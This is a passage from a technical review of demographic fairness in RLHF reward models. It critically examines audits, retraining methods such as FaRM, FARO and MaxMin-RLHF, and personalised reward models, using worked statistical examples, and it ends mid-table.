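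The comparison is a hard test for group information because the model had already learned from each person's own labels. Group information might help more with a new user about whom nothing else is known. The researchers also looked at one attribute at a time and at toxicity in general, so they may have missed effects in groups defined by more than one attribute or on comments that attack a particular group.

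*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar result with larger language models. Training them on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of how individual raters would judge a text, but training on each rater's earlier judgements helped considerably.

Opinion surveys suggest that people's demographic traits and politics usually predict their answers only weakly. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) examined 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Within a country, age, gender, education, income and left-right position together had a median correlation of 0.21 with people's answers, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. The highest correlation, 0.47, was for how people felt about their household income.

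A gap between groups can be real, large and worth fixing even when group membership is a poor predictor of what any one member wants. Suppose two equally large groups choose between the same two answers, and 60% of one group picks A but only 40% of the other does. Group membership explains just 4% of the variation in choices, and guessing a person's choice from their group would be wrong 40% of the time. Yet a reward model that always ranks A first would agree with 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 20 points.

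### Partial pooling and census weights

Small groups leave an auditor with a choice between reporting noisy figures and leaving people out. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data:

pooled estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

Here w is the variance of the real differences between groups, divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the group's rate. Suppose the overall agreement rate is 65%, real differences between groups have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one group's measured rate is 75%. The estimate for that group is 74% if it has 5,000 independent pairs, 70% if it has 500, and 66% if it has 50. A small group that really is unusual will therefore look ordinary until more data arrive.

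Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use partial pooling in HUMAINE, a large comparison of chatbots. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, where all three work. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The statistical model gives each of 28 chatbots an overall skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and estimates from the data how strongly to pull those adjustments towards zero.

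Some auditors recruit participants through Prolific and then reweight the results to match census shares. If people under 35 make up half of a sample but 30% of the population, and the agreement rates are 70% for them and 60% for everyone else, reweighting lowers the overall rate from 65% to 63%. This corrects the average but doesn't change the 10-point gap between the two age groups. It also can't correct for differences between people who join Prolific and others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

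Age divided HUMAINE's participants most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

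Petrova and colleagues do not say how far ranks would move by chance. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in skill could move one of them several places. HUMAINE also ranks chatbots rather than testing reward models. Even so, its result is a reason not to dismiss age just because the PRISM audit found smaller gaps for age than for religion, which was divided into more groups, and much smaller ones.

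The model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it could miss patterns specific to people who share a combination of these attributes. The researchers checked for this by examining tie rates for each combination of two attributes. In the United Kingdom, the combination of politics and ethnicity accounted for half the variation between groups, and one group's tie rate was 8.5 points away from what the separate effects predicted. But the smallest group, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 comparisons. A tie rate near 11% from so few comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily produce a deviation of that size.

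### What a credible audit should report

At a minimum, an auditor should publish:

- the number of people and the number of pairs in each group, with an account of how the raters were recruited;
- each group's agreement rate, with a margin of error that allows for repeated choices by the same person;
- the gap that random shuffling of people between groups would produce, next to the observed gap;
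- the number of tests run, since Li and colleagues' nine models and nine attributes make 81, of which about four would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance;
- a comparison on shared prompts or the same mix of topics, with an estimate of each group's internal disagreement where several members judged the same pair;
- how often members of each group contradict themselves on repeated items;
- where the answers came from, and how often a set included the values on which the groups might differ.

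Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Judging individuals requires that many repeats, which would nearly double the work of a typical PRISM participant. An auditor comparing groups can instead ask each person to repeat a few items and pool the results.

An audit that finds no gap should also report how large a gap it could have missed. With two groups of 500 pairs, 19 from each person and the same correlation of 0.05, a standard test would miss a real difference of 8 points about half the time.

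## Retraining one reward model to treat groups more evenly

A developer who finds a gap between groups can keep one reward model for everyone and retrain it to bring the groups' results closer together. The retrained model still can't rank the same two answers differently for different raters. It can help a badly served group by correcting errors that mainly hurt that group, or by settling on a compromise between groups. But the gap can also shrink through what philosophers call levelling down, where the model gets worse for the groups it served well without getting better for the others.

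### Pushing the scores of different voices together

Li and colleagues followed their audit with a retraining method called Fair Reward Modeling, or FaRM. It uses the short answers to controversial questions that language models had written in the voices of different groups. The researchers took pairs of answers to the same question that the reward model scored very differently, then trained the model to minimise

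(1 − λ) × average of (score of one answer − score of the other)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second keeps the model close to its original version. A model that gave every answer the same score would minimize the loss if λ were 0, and the original model would minimize it if λ were 1. The loss doesn't use people's choices, so the model stays accurate only to the extent that small changes in its parameters preserve what it had already learned.

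The researchers tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. The last four rows of the table show accuracy percentages in RewardBench's four categories.

| | Gemma, 2 billion parameters: before | After | Llama, 3 billion parameters: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap, nine attributes (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
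| Mean squared score difference between voices | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Chat Hard | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Li and colleagues put the cost at 8% of the models' reward-modelling ability. That sounds modest, but the Llama model's average error rate across the four categories nearly doubled, from 9% to 18%. (The Gemma model is less informative, because it started no better than guessing on two of the four.)

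The benefit is hard to establish. In the Llama model, the score difference between voices fell to about a sixth of its original size, but dividing every score by 2.4 would have done the same without changing any rankings. The agreement gap is better evidence because rescaling the scores can't affect it.

However, a reward model that guessed at random on every pair would also have a small measured gap. With PRISM's group sizes and about 50 independent pairs per person, chance alone would make the nine gaps average roughly 3 points, mostly because some groups have only a few members. A model that served every group equally well would average about the same. FaRM's 3.1 is therefore close to the smallest gap one could expect to measure, and either kind of model could have produced it.

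The benchmark scores suggest that FaRM did not reduce the Llama model to guessing. On average, the model kept 78% of the margin by which its accuracy had exceeded the 50% expected from chance. If its agreement with every group had moved towards 50% by the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk only from 5.5 to about 4.3 points. But PRISM's pairs are harder than the benchmark's, so the model could have lost more accuracy on them.

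Li and colleagues write that agreement improved for groups the model had served badly and fell slightly for some it had served well. This would be a good outcome, but they don't publish each group's agreement rate before and after retraining, so readers can't check this claim.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairness" in a different sense from FaRM. It treats rewards as a resource to be allocated fairly across answers, to counter general biases in scoring. Li and colleagues point out in their comparison of earlier work that this kind of fairness is not about demographic groups.

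### Adding limits to the ordinary loss

Choi and colleagues developed FARO, which keeps the ordinary loss on raters' choices and adds limits on the differences between groups. The main version limits how much groups can differ in the average probability that the model gives to the answer the rater picked. Choi and colleagues call this "demographic parity", but it is closer to equal expected agreement.

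Suppose this average is 0.66 for one group and 0.60 for another, and the developer allows a difference of 0.02. The excess is 0.04. FARO turns this excess into a penalty using a Lagrangian, a standard way to optimise something under constraints:

total loss = loss on raters' choices + λ × excess over the limit

Here λ is the weight of the penalty for exceeding the limit, and training sets it automatically. It starts at zero, so the first round is ordinary training. After each round, the procedure raises λ if the model still exceeds the limit and lowers it if the model is below the limit, then trains the reward model again. A cap stops λ from growing indefinitely.

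Comparing every pair of groups takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. Nine groups formed from three genders and three kinds of employment make 36 pairs. FARO instead picks one reference group and compares the other eight with it, a shortcut called anchoring. This makes the guarantee looser. If every group is within 2 points of the reference group, two groups could still be 4 points apart, with one 2 points above the reference and the other 2 points below. A small reference group would be a poor choice because its sampling error would affect every comparison.

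A more serious weakness is that the gap in average probability can be small even when the gap in agreement is large. Choi and colleagues state that their measure is an upper bound on the true violation, but a simple case contradicts this. In the earlier example, group A's members pick answer 1 in 90% of cases and group B's in only 20%. If the model gives answer 1 a probability of 51%, the picked answer has an average probability of 0.508 in group A and 0.494 in group B. This 1.4-point gap would satisfy a 2-point limit. But the model still ranks answer 1 first, so it agrees with 90% of A's choices and 20% of B's.

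So a reward model can satisfy FARO by becoming less confident, without matching anyone's preferences more often. That might still help group B once the model is in use. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either answer. Lowering the reward model's probability for answer 1 from the pooled model's 76% to 51% would reduce the policy's odds of writing that answer from about 100,000:1 to about 1.5:1.

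### Does a fairer reward model make a fairer policy?

Choi and colleagues present a theorem comparing two policies trained with the same β and the same reference model, one on FARO's scores and the other on an ordinary reward model's scores. Under the theorem, the FARO-trained policy's group gap should be no larger than the other's, apart from a small error term.

The proof relies on the fact that a larger difference between two scores produces a larger difference between the policy's probabilities. It doesn't follow that a smaller group gap in the reward model must produce a smaller group gap in the policy, which is the proof's conclusion. The reward model's gap is an average over pairs, and training the policy changes some pairs far more than others.

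In this invented example, two groups ask different questions, β is again 0.1, and the policy chooses between two answers that are equally likely under the reference model.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model: probability of the answer the group prefers | 75% on every pair | 65% on every pair | 10 |
| Resulting policy: how often it writes that answer | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
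| "Fair" reward model: probability of the answer the group prefers | 70% on every pair | 95% on half, 45% on half | 0 |
| Resulting policy: how often it writes that answer | 100% | 56% | 44 |

The first reward model has a 10-point gap in average probability but ranks every pair correctly. The second has no gap, but it ranks half of group B's pairs wrongly, and policy training magnifies these errors. A fair reward model may often lead to a fairer policy in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

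A second result limits how much worse the policy can become than the reference model:

policy's gap ≤ reference model's gap + √(2 × divergence from the reference model)

A gap between probabilities can't exceed 1, and the square root reaches 1 when the divergence is 0.5 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). Beyond that point the bound allows any gap. Half a nat is very little, since generating four answers and keeping the highest-scoring one already moves a policy by about 0.6 nats, by the usual formula. Choi and colleagues keep the best of ten in one of their experiments, which gives about 1.4 nats and a bound of 1.67. A small β lets the divergence grow, yet they describe the result as protection even when β is close to zero.

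FARO's guarantee for the reward model itself also assumes convexity, roughly that averaging two solutions never gives a worse one. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption.

### What the FARO experiments measured

In the cleanest test of FARO, Choi and colleagues used US census records to predict whether people had jobs, with no language model involved. Compared with an unconstrained classifier, FARO cut the demographic parity gap from 3.7 points to 0.7. Accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9%, a difference small enough to be noise. A limit on group differences can therefore work with little or no loss of accuracy. But whether someone has a job is a fact, whereas two groups can disagree about which answer is better and both be right.

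For language models, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small chatbots. They tested these reward models on BBQ, the stereotype test that Yang also used, and counted the choice each one scored highest as its answer. The table covers the ambiguous stories, where "unknown" is correct. A bias score of zero means no lean towards or away from stereotypes. The ranges cover FARO's three types of limit.

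| Starting model | Bias, original | Bias, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 to 13.0 | 63.9% | 62.9% to 63.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.0 to 10.9 | 42.1% | 44.0% to 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 8.0 to 10.9 | 59.0% | 57.7% to 59.2% |

Bias fell in all nine cases. Accuracy changed little for two of the models and rose for the third. The limit on expected agreement produced the largest drop in bias, for Gemma.

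The other benchmark, HolisticBias, has prompts that mention many kinds of identity, such as a disability or a gender. The researchers generated ten answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and measured its toxicity with a separate classifier. With Gemma, the selected answers were 54% to 81% less toxic than answers taken directly from the chatbot, compared with 29% for the baseline. With the other two models, FARO reduced toxicity by only 0.5% to 9%.

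These experiments don't isolate the effect of the fairness limits, because they compare against the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM in the ordinary way. PRISM's participants may have disliked stereotyped and toxic answers, in which case any reward model trained on their ratings would show some improvement. The researchers also used previously published scores for Gemma's original BBQ results instead of running the test themselves.

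The benchmarks also don't measure what FARO is designed to equalise. A reward model could avoid stereotypes about Muslims and still predict Muslim raters' choices badly. Choi and colleagues report that their own fairness measures improved, by 0.55 for the version of Gemma with the largest drop in bias. But they give only the size of the improvement, without figures for each group, so the improvement could come from better predictions for the worst-served group or worse ones for the best-served.

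### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach is to make the lowest result as high as possible, whether or not the groups end up equal. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, for training the policy. It learns a reward model for each group but produces one policy for everyone, which should maximise

(lowest average score that any group's reward model gives the policy's answers) − β × (divergence from the reference model)

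At each training step, the method finds the group whose reward model gives the policy the lowest average score, then adjusts the policy to raise that score. Which group scores lowest can change during training.

The method doesn't need group labels. It can start with several reward models, assign each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat. In an experiment with 60 simulated raters of two types, this sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. Real demographic groups overlap much more in their tastes than the simulated types did. The groups found this way also may not match any demographic attribute.

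The objective compares average scores from different reward models, which is a problem because those scores have no common zero. Suppose group A's reward model scores answer 1 higher than answer 2 by 2.20 points, and group B's scores it lower by 1.39 points. Three ways of setting the zero predict the raters' choices identically but lead to different best policies (ignoring β). If both models give answer 2 a score of zero, group B's average score is never higher than group A's, and the best policy always writes answer 2. If each model gives its own group's favourite a score of zero, the best policy writes answer 1 in 61% of cases. If each model's two scores average zero, the best policy writes answer 1 in 50% of cases.

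Comparing each group's improvement over the reference model would cancel out the arbitrary zero point of the reward scores, though one group's scores could still be more spread out than another's.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. Four-fifths of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. This could satisfy both groups because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to whether reviews were positive.

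A larger experiment had three versions, each using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Each cell gives the win rates for the first group and then the second, which was the minority when the groups were unequal.

| Preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, 10 to 1 |
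|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Set 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Set 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Compared with the last column, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But the researchers appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers from both groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group's win rate rose by 2 to 8 points and the first group's by 1 to 2. With 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these gains could be due to chance.

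Ramesh, Hu and colleagues developed a related method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores' missing zero is no longer a problem. But a group whose members often disagree with each other will have a high loss however well the model serves it, so the method may keep giving extra weight to a group it can't help.

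### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF learns a small group's reward model only from that group's choices. If a group supplies 1% of a dataset of 10,000 choices, its reward model is trained on just 100, and the statistical error is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The method being tested is meant to protect the worst-off group, but the policy's results for the minority got worse as the minority's share of the data fell. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data for its results to come close to the majority's.

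Their alternative assumes that groups judge answers by the same traits but give them different weights. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. A shared layer, trained on everybody's choices, reduces the list to a few traits, and each group has its own weights on those traits:

score for a group = sum over traits of (group's weight on the trait × amount of the trait in the answer)

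If the list has 1,000 numbers, a separate reward model has to learn 1,000 weights from the minority's choices. With two shared traits, the minority's choices are needed only to learn how to divide the weight between those traits. The policy is then trained for the worst-off group as before, with scores lowered where the data leave them uncertain.

Mukherjee and colleagues claim to prove that the error for every group shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. As stated, this can't be right, because the weights for a group that contributed no choices would stay unknown, however many choices other people made. The more modest claim, that sharing traits reduces how much must be learned from a small group's own choices, is sound if the groups really do share traits.

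They tested the method on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics problems and conversations with a single reply. The first two used simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For mathematics, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to explaining through guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks. A policy trained on the minority's and majority's true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

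| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for every minority of 10% or less, which supports the basic idea. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better for minorities of 15% and 20%. The researchers write that SharedRep-RLHF "dominates" on win rate there, but at those two shares it also lost on win rate, by about 6 and 9 points.

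The mathematics results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and SharedRep-RLHF's score fell as the minority supplied more data. Variation between training runs may explain this, and the paper's small margins of error (at most 0.004 for mathematics) probably don't include that variation.

By design, the groups in each experiment share a preference, for brevity in the reviews and for correctness in the mathematics. Religious and secular raters might both prefer clear writing, and a common layer could learn that from everyone. But the layer would help much less with answers they disagree about, because the few religious raters would still have to provide most of the information about what they want.

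### Levelling down and the price in accuracy

Requiring equal results can make every group worse off. Suppose raters choose between two answers. Group A is 80% of the raters, and its members pick the first answer 90% of the time, while group B's members pick it 60% of the time. Ordinary training gives the first answer a probability of 84%. The answer a rater picks then has an average probability of 77% in group A and 57% in group B. The only way to make these two figures equal is to give both answers 50%, which lowers both figures to 50%. A method that maximises the lower figure would never do this, so training for the worst-off group is safer in this respect than limiting the gap between groups.

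If group B instead picks answer 1 only 20% of the time, both approaches lead to 50%. Group A's figure falls from 71% to 50% and group B's rises from 34% to 50%. Because group B gains, this is a transfer rather than levelling down. Whether that gain justifies the larger loss to a larger group is a moral question that the training method can't settle. A reward model that takes the group as input could avoid the choice.

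Real datasets contain many pairs, so a model may be able to improve its predictions for one group on some of them without losing much elsewhere. The clearest figures on this trade-off come from Chakraborty and colleagues, who trained an ordinary single reward model on different mixes of raters simulated by GPT-4. The last column averages the two groups' accuracies, weighted for a population with ten majority members for each minority member.

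| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 69.9% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 70.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 67.1% |

Moving from the most unequal mix to equal numbers raised accuracy for the minority by 28 points and lowered it for the majority by 5. Accuracy across the whole population fell by just under 2 points. The minority's accuracy rose too much for levelling down to explain the result. The trade-off would be less favourable if the groups wanted opposite answers on every pair, because any gain for one group would then be an equal loss for the other. Simulated raters may also be more consistent than real ones, and so easier to learn from.

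Balancing the raters needs no special loss, so it is an obvious baseline for FaRM and FARO, but neither paper includes that comparison. A second useful baseline would be the original reward model with random noise added to its scores until its overall accuracy falls to that of the retrained model. A researcher could then compare each group's agreement rate under the two models. If the worst-served group's rate is no higher under the retrained model than under the noisy one, the retraining has not helped that group.

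## Reward models that take the group or the user as input

A reward model that receives information about the rater can rank the same answers differently for different people, so it can serve one group better without serving another worse. But some models of this kind were less accurate than an ordinary reward model at predicting the preferences of people with unusual tastes.

### Four ways to add the rater

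The simplest design is to train a separate reward model for each group, as in MaxMin-RLHF. This prevents the majority's preferences from influencing the minority's model, but a small group's model then has to learn even the preferences all groups share, such as a dislike of garbled text, from that group's data alone.

A developer can instead keep one model and add the rater's group to its input, for example as a line stating their age and religion. Everyone's choices then train the same model, and the label only has to account for the differences between groups. The labels have to be included during training, because when Yang added descriptions to the prompts of reward models that were already trained, the scores barely changed.

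If the data include no demographic details, a developer can cluster raters by their choices and train a reward model for each cluster. MaxMin-RLHF can also do this.

Personalised reward models score responses for an individual user. Many use a user embedding, a list of numbers for each person that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. As a result, people who make similar choices end up with similar numbers. A new user has no embedding, so some models estimate their preferences from a few past choices or include those choices in the input.

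### The claim that nobody loses

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the general case for personalisation. A single model follows the majority, so someone with minority tastes in formality, length and level of detail is poorly served on all three. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because users with minority tastes gain and users with common tastes keep the service they already had.

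The paper cites average gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, but it doesn't rule out worse results for some users.

Gârbacea would also limit what adapts to the user. Tone, length and technical level could vary freely, while facts and safety information would stay the same for everyone. Topics that involve values would need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that personalisation would destroy shared standards, but it is hard to build into a reward model because a recorded choice doesn't show whether the rater liked an answer's tone or its claims. If some raters prefer answers with false medical claims, a reward model conditioned on those raters will learn to score such answers highly.

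### What information about raters can buy

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) work out how much a developer needs to know about raters. They assume that people fall into types, each with its own reward function, and look for the single policy with the highest average reward across types, after the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. They prove that a developer can't identify this policy from raters' anonymous choices, no matter how many are collected.

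One of their proofs runs roughly as follows. Suppose that, in any population of raters, 99 out of every 100 are replaced with people who don't care which answer they get, and the remaining one cares 100 times as strongly as before. The average reward of every answer is unchanged, but nearly all the recorded choices are now coin tosses. With numbers larger than 100, the data get as close to an even split as you like, whichever answer has the higher average, so no method can recover the average from them.

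The paper also gives an example in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average reward than medium ones, but ordinary DPO, trained on anonymous choices, ranks medium first.

Knowing which choices came from the same person already helps. In the earlier two-group example, 80% of raters pick answer 1 with probability 0.9 and the other 20% with probability 0.2, so raters pick it 76% of the time overall. If all raters were alike, someone who judged the pair twice would pick answer 1 both times in 58% of cases, compared with 66% with the two groups. The extra 8 points measure how much raters differ from each other, and Shirali and colleagues use this quantity to correct DPO's loss. They estimate it with a model trained on different choices by the same person,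 so nobody has to judge the same pair twice. The method requires only an anonymous identifier for each rater, but many public datasets lack one. The correction is only approximate, and the developer still doesn't learn from it what either group wants.

In the most informative dataset they consider, a rater of every type judges every pair. DPO-style training can then find the best policy, but with four or more types it has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. If each type were equally likely to pick either answer, four types would agree on one pair in eight, and ten types on one in 512. To use the rest of the data, the developer has to train separate reward models and average them. So group-conditioned reward models can be useful even to a developer who plans to release one chatbot for everybody.

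Averaging the groups' own reward models doesn't protect a minority, however. In the two-group example, the average weighted by group size favours answer 1 by 1.48 points, more than the pooled model's 1.15. The minority would be better off only with a policy of its own or with extra weight in the average.

### Users with rare tastes

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, used simulated users to test whether personalised reward models work equally well for people with common and rare tastes. On the Personal-LLM dataset, each of 100 users scored answers with a random mixture of ten existing reward models, drawn so that one model usually got nearly all the weight. They defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the others shared least. On the DSP dataset, each of 500 users always wanted one style of answer. The majority wanted academic (60% of users) or business style (25%), and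 the minority wanted one of three other styles (5% each).

The table shows accuracy in percent. VPL and GPO infer a user's tastes from their choices. VPL compresses the choices into a short code, while GPO uses an additional network trained to adapt to new groups. P-RLHF uses user embeddings. The next two rows add standard fairness measures to P-RLHF, and the last row is the researchers' own method.

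| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF, extra weight on minority pairs | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| P-RLHF, penalty for differences between users | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
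| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO predicted minority users' preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model, which has no information about the user. VPL was 6 points less accurate, a difference of about 19 pairs out of 300, which could be due to chance. GPO's accuracy of 34% can't be due to chance. It is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPO must often have applied other users' tastes to people who wanted the opposite. But P-RLHF improved on the ordinary model by 14 points for the minority on Personal-LLM and 38 on DSP. The results are therefore evidence against particular designs more than against personalisation in general.

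### Why rare preferences stay under-trained

Zhao and colleagues blame the training loss, which adds up errors over all pairs. If 85% of the pairs come from users with common tastes, learning those tastes lowers the total fastest. A majority user also benefits from the choices of the many users with similar tastes, while a minority user with the same 20 training pairs gets little help from others. The researchers trained for only one or two passes through the data, so longer training might have reduced the problem.

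Even a perfectly trained model that has to infer tastes from a few past choices would also need more evidence from people with rare tastes before it treated them correctly. Suppose 15% of users belong to a minority whose members make a certain kind of choice 80% of the time, while everyone else makes it 20% of the time. After one such choice, the probability that the user belongs to the minority is only 41%, so guessing the majority's taste still maximises average accuracy. After two such choices, the probability is 74%, and the best guess becomes the minority's taste.

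### Specialists and a shared student

PAFO starts with a P-RLHF-style model trained on everyone, which also sees some of the user's past choices. The researchers then continue training a copy on minority pairs alone, which makes it a specialist. The final model begins as a copy of the specialist and trains on everyone's pairs again, with

total loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × distance from the relevant specialist's prediction

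The final model is trained by distillation, which means it learns to match another model's predictions. Its target is the minority specialist's probability for pairs from minority users, and the probability from the model trained on everyone for pairs from majority users. The group label is used during training to choose the target, but it is never an input to the final model, so the developer doesn't need to know a user's group after training.

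PAFO raised accuracy for the minority by just under 5 points over P-RLHF on both datasets. The specialist alone reached 86.7% for the minority on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% and 49.4%. PAFO achieved only about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a Pareto improvement. On Personal-LLM, both groups did better with PAFO than with any other method. On DSP, PAFO's majority accuracy was 78.72%, slightly above P-RLHF's 78.40% but below the ordinary reward model's 78.76%. PAFO therefore narrowly fails to meet the paper's own definition of a Pareto improvement if the ordinary model is the baseline, but the difference is about four pairs in 8,500, which is negligible in practice.

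A more serious problem is that the "majority" on DSP combines academic and business users. If accuracy fell by 2 points for business users and rose by 0.8 points for academic users, the combined figure would hardly change. The three minority styles are also combined, even though the method initializes the final model from the specialist model for one randomly chosen minority group. Showing that no group loses accuracy requires a separate figure for each group.

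The simpler remedy of giving minority pairs extra weight also raised accuracy for both groups on Personal-LLM. The researchers tried weights only up to 1.3, which increases the minority's share of the loss from 15% to about 19%, so a larger weight might have come closer to PAFO. (On DSP, the extra weight did cost the majority 2 points.)

The simulated users make the task easier than it would be with people. They never contradict themselves, and each Personal-LLM pair contains a user's favourite and least favourite of eight answers. "Minority" here means users whose choices few others share, and the experiments include no demographic groups.

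### Clusters and a majority that was not one

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested learned clusters, also with simulated raters. Of the 60 raters, 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical, formal ones. The raters followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time. The method, PA-RLHF, sorted the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the answers they chose, then trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

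| Group, as the paper names it | Single reward model | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 ("minority") | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 ("majority") | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 ("minority") | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap, in points | 15.9 | 9.6 |

The gap narrowed and the "majority" group gained 7 points, but it went from the best-served group to the worst-served. All three groups had 20 raters, so none was actually a majority. The study therefore can't support its conclusion that the single model failed the other groups because they were outnumbered. It does show that averaging conflicting preferences can fail even when the groups are the same size.

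The single model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than a coin toss, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test set came from a held-out quarter of the raters, so it had roughly 240 of the 971 comparisons. With so few, 46.9% is about one standard error below 50%, so the model may have learned nothing useful from three groups with conflicting preferences. Leaving answer length out of the model's inputs probably hurt its accuracy too, since the raters chose partly by length.

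Each group had only about 80 test comparisons. In a test that small, three groups with identical true accuracy would show an average gap of about 9 points, so the final gap of 9.6 points could be entirely noise. The 21-point rise in overall accuracy is too large to be noise, but it may be overstated, because the paper doesn't state whether the choices used to place a held-out rater in a cluster were also the ones used to test the model's predictions.

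### One reward model per country

The best evidence on real people comes from Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. They took two existing reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and trained them separately for each country on data from PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They tested each resulting model on held-out people from the same country.

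Their method, SCPO, uses the existing model as a reference for mainstream taste. It can drop training pairs on which the reference already agrees with the country's rater, and it gives less weight to pairs on which the reference strongly disagrees:

weight = e^((reference score of the preferred answer − reference score of the other) / β), with a maximum of 1

Here β only controls how steeply the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair gets a weight of 37% if the reference scores the rater's choice one point lower than the other answer, and 5% if the gap is three points.

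| Starting model and training | Average accuracy | Lowest country | Gap between countries, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
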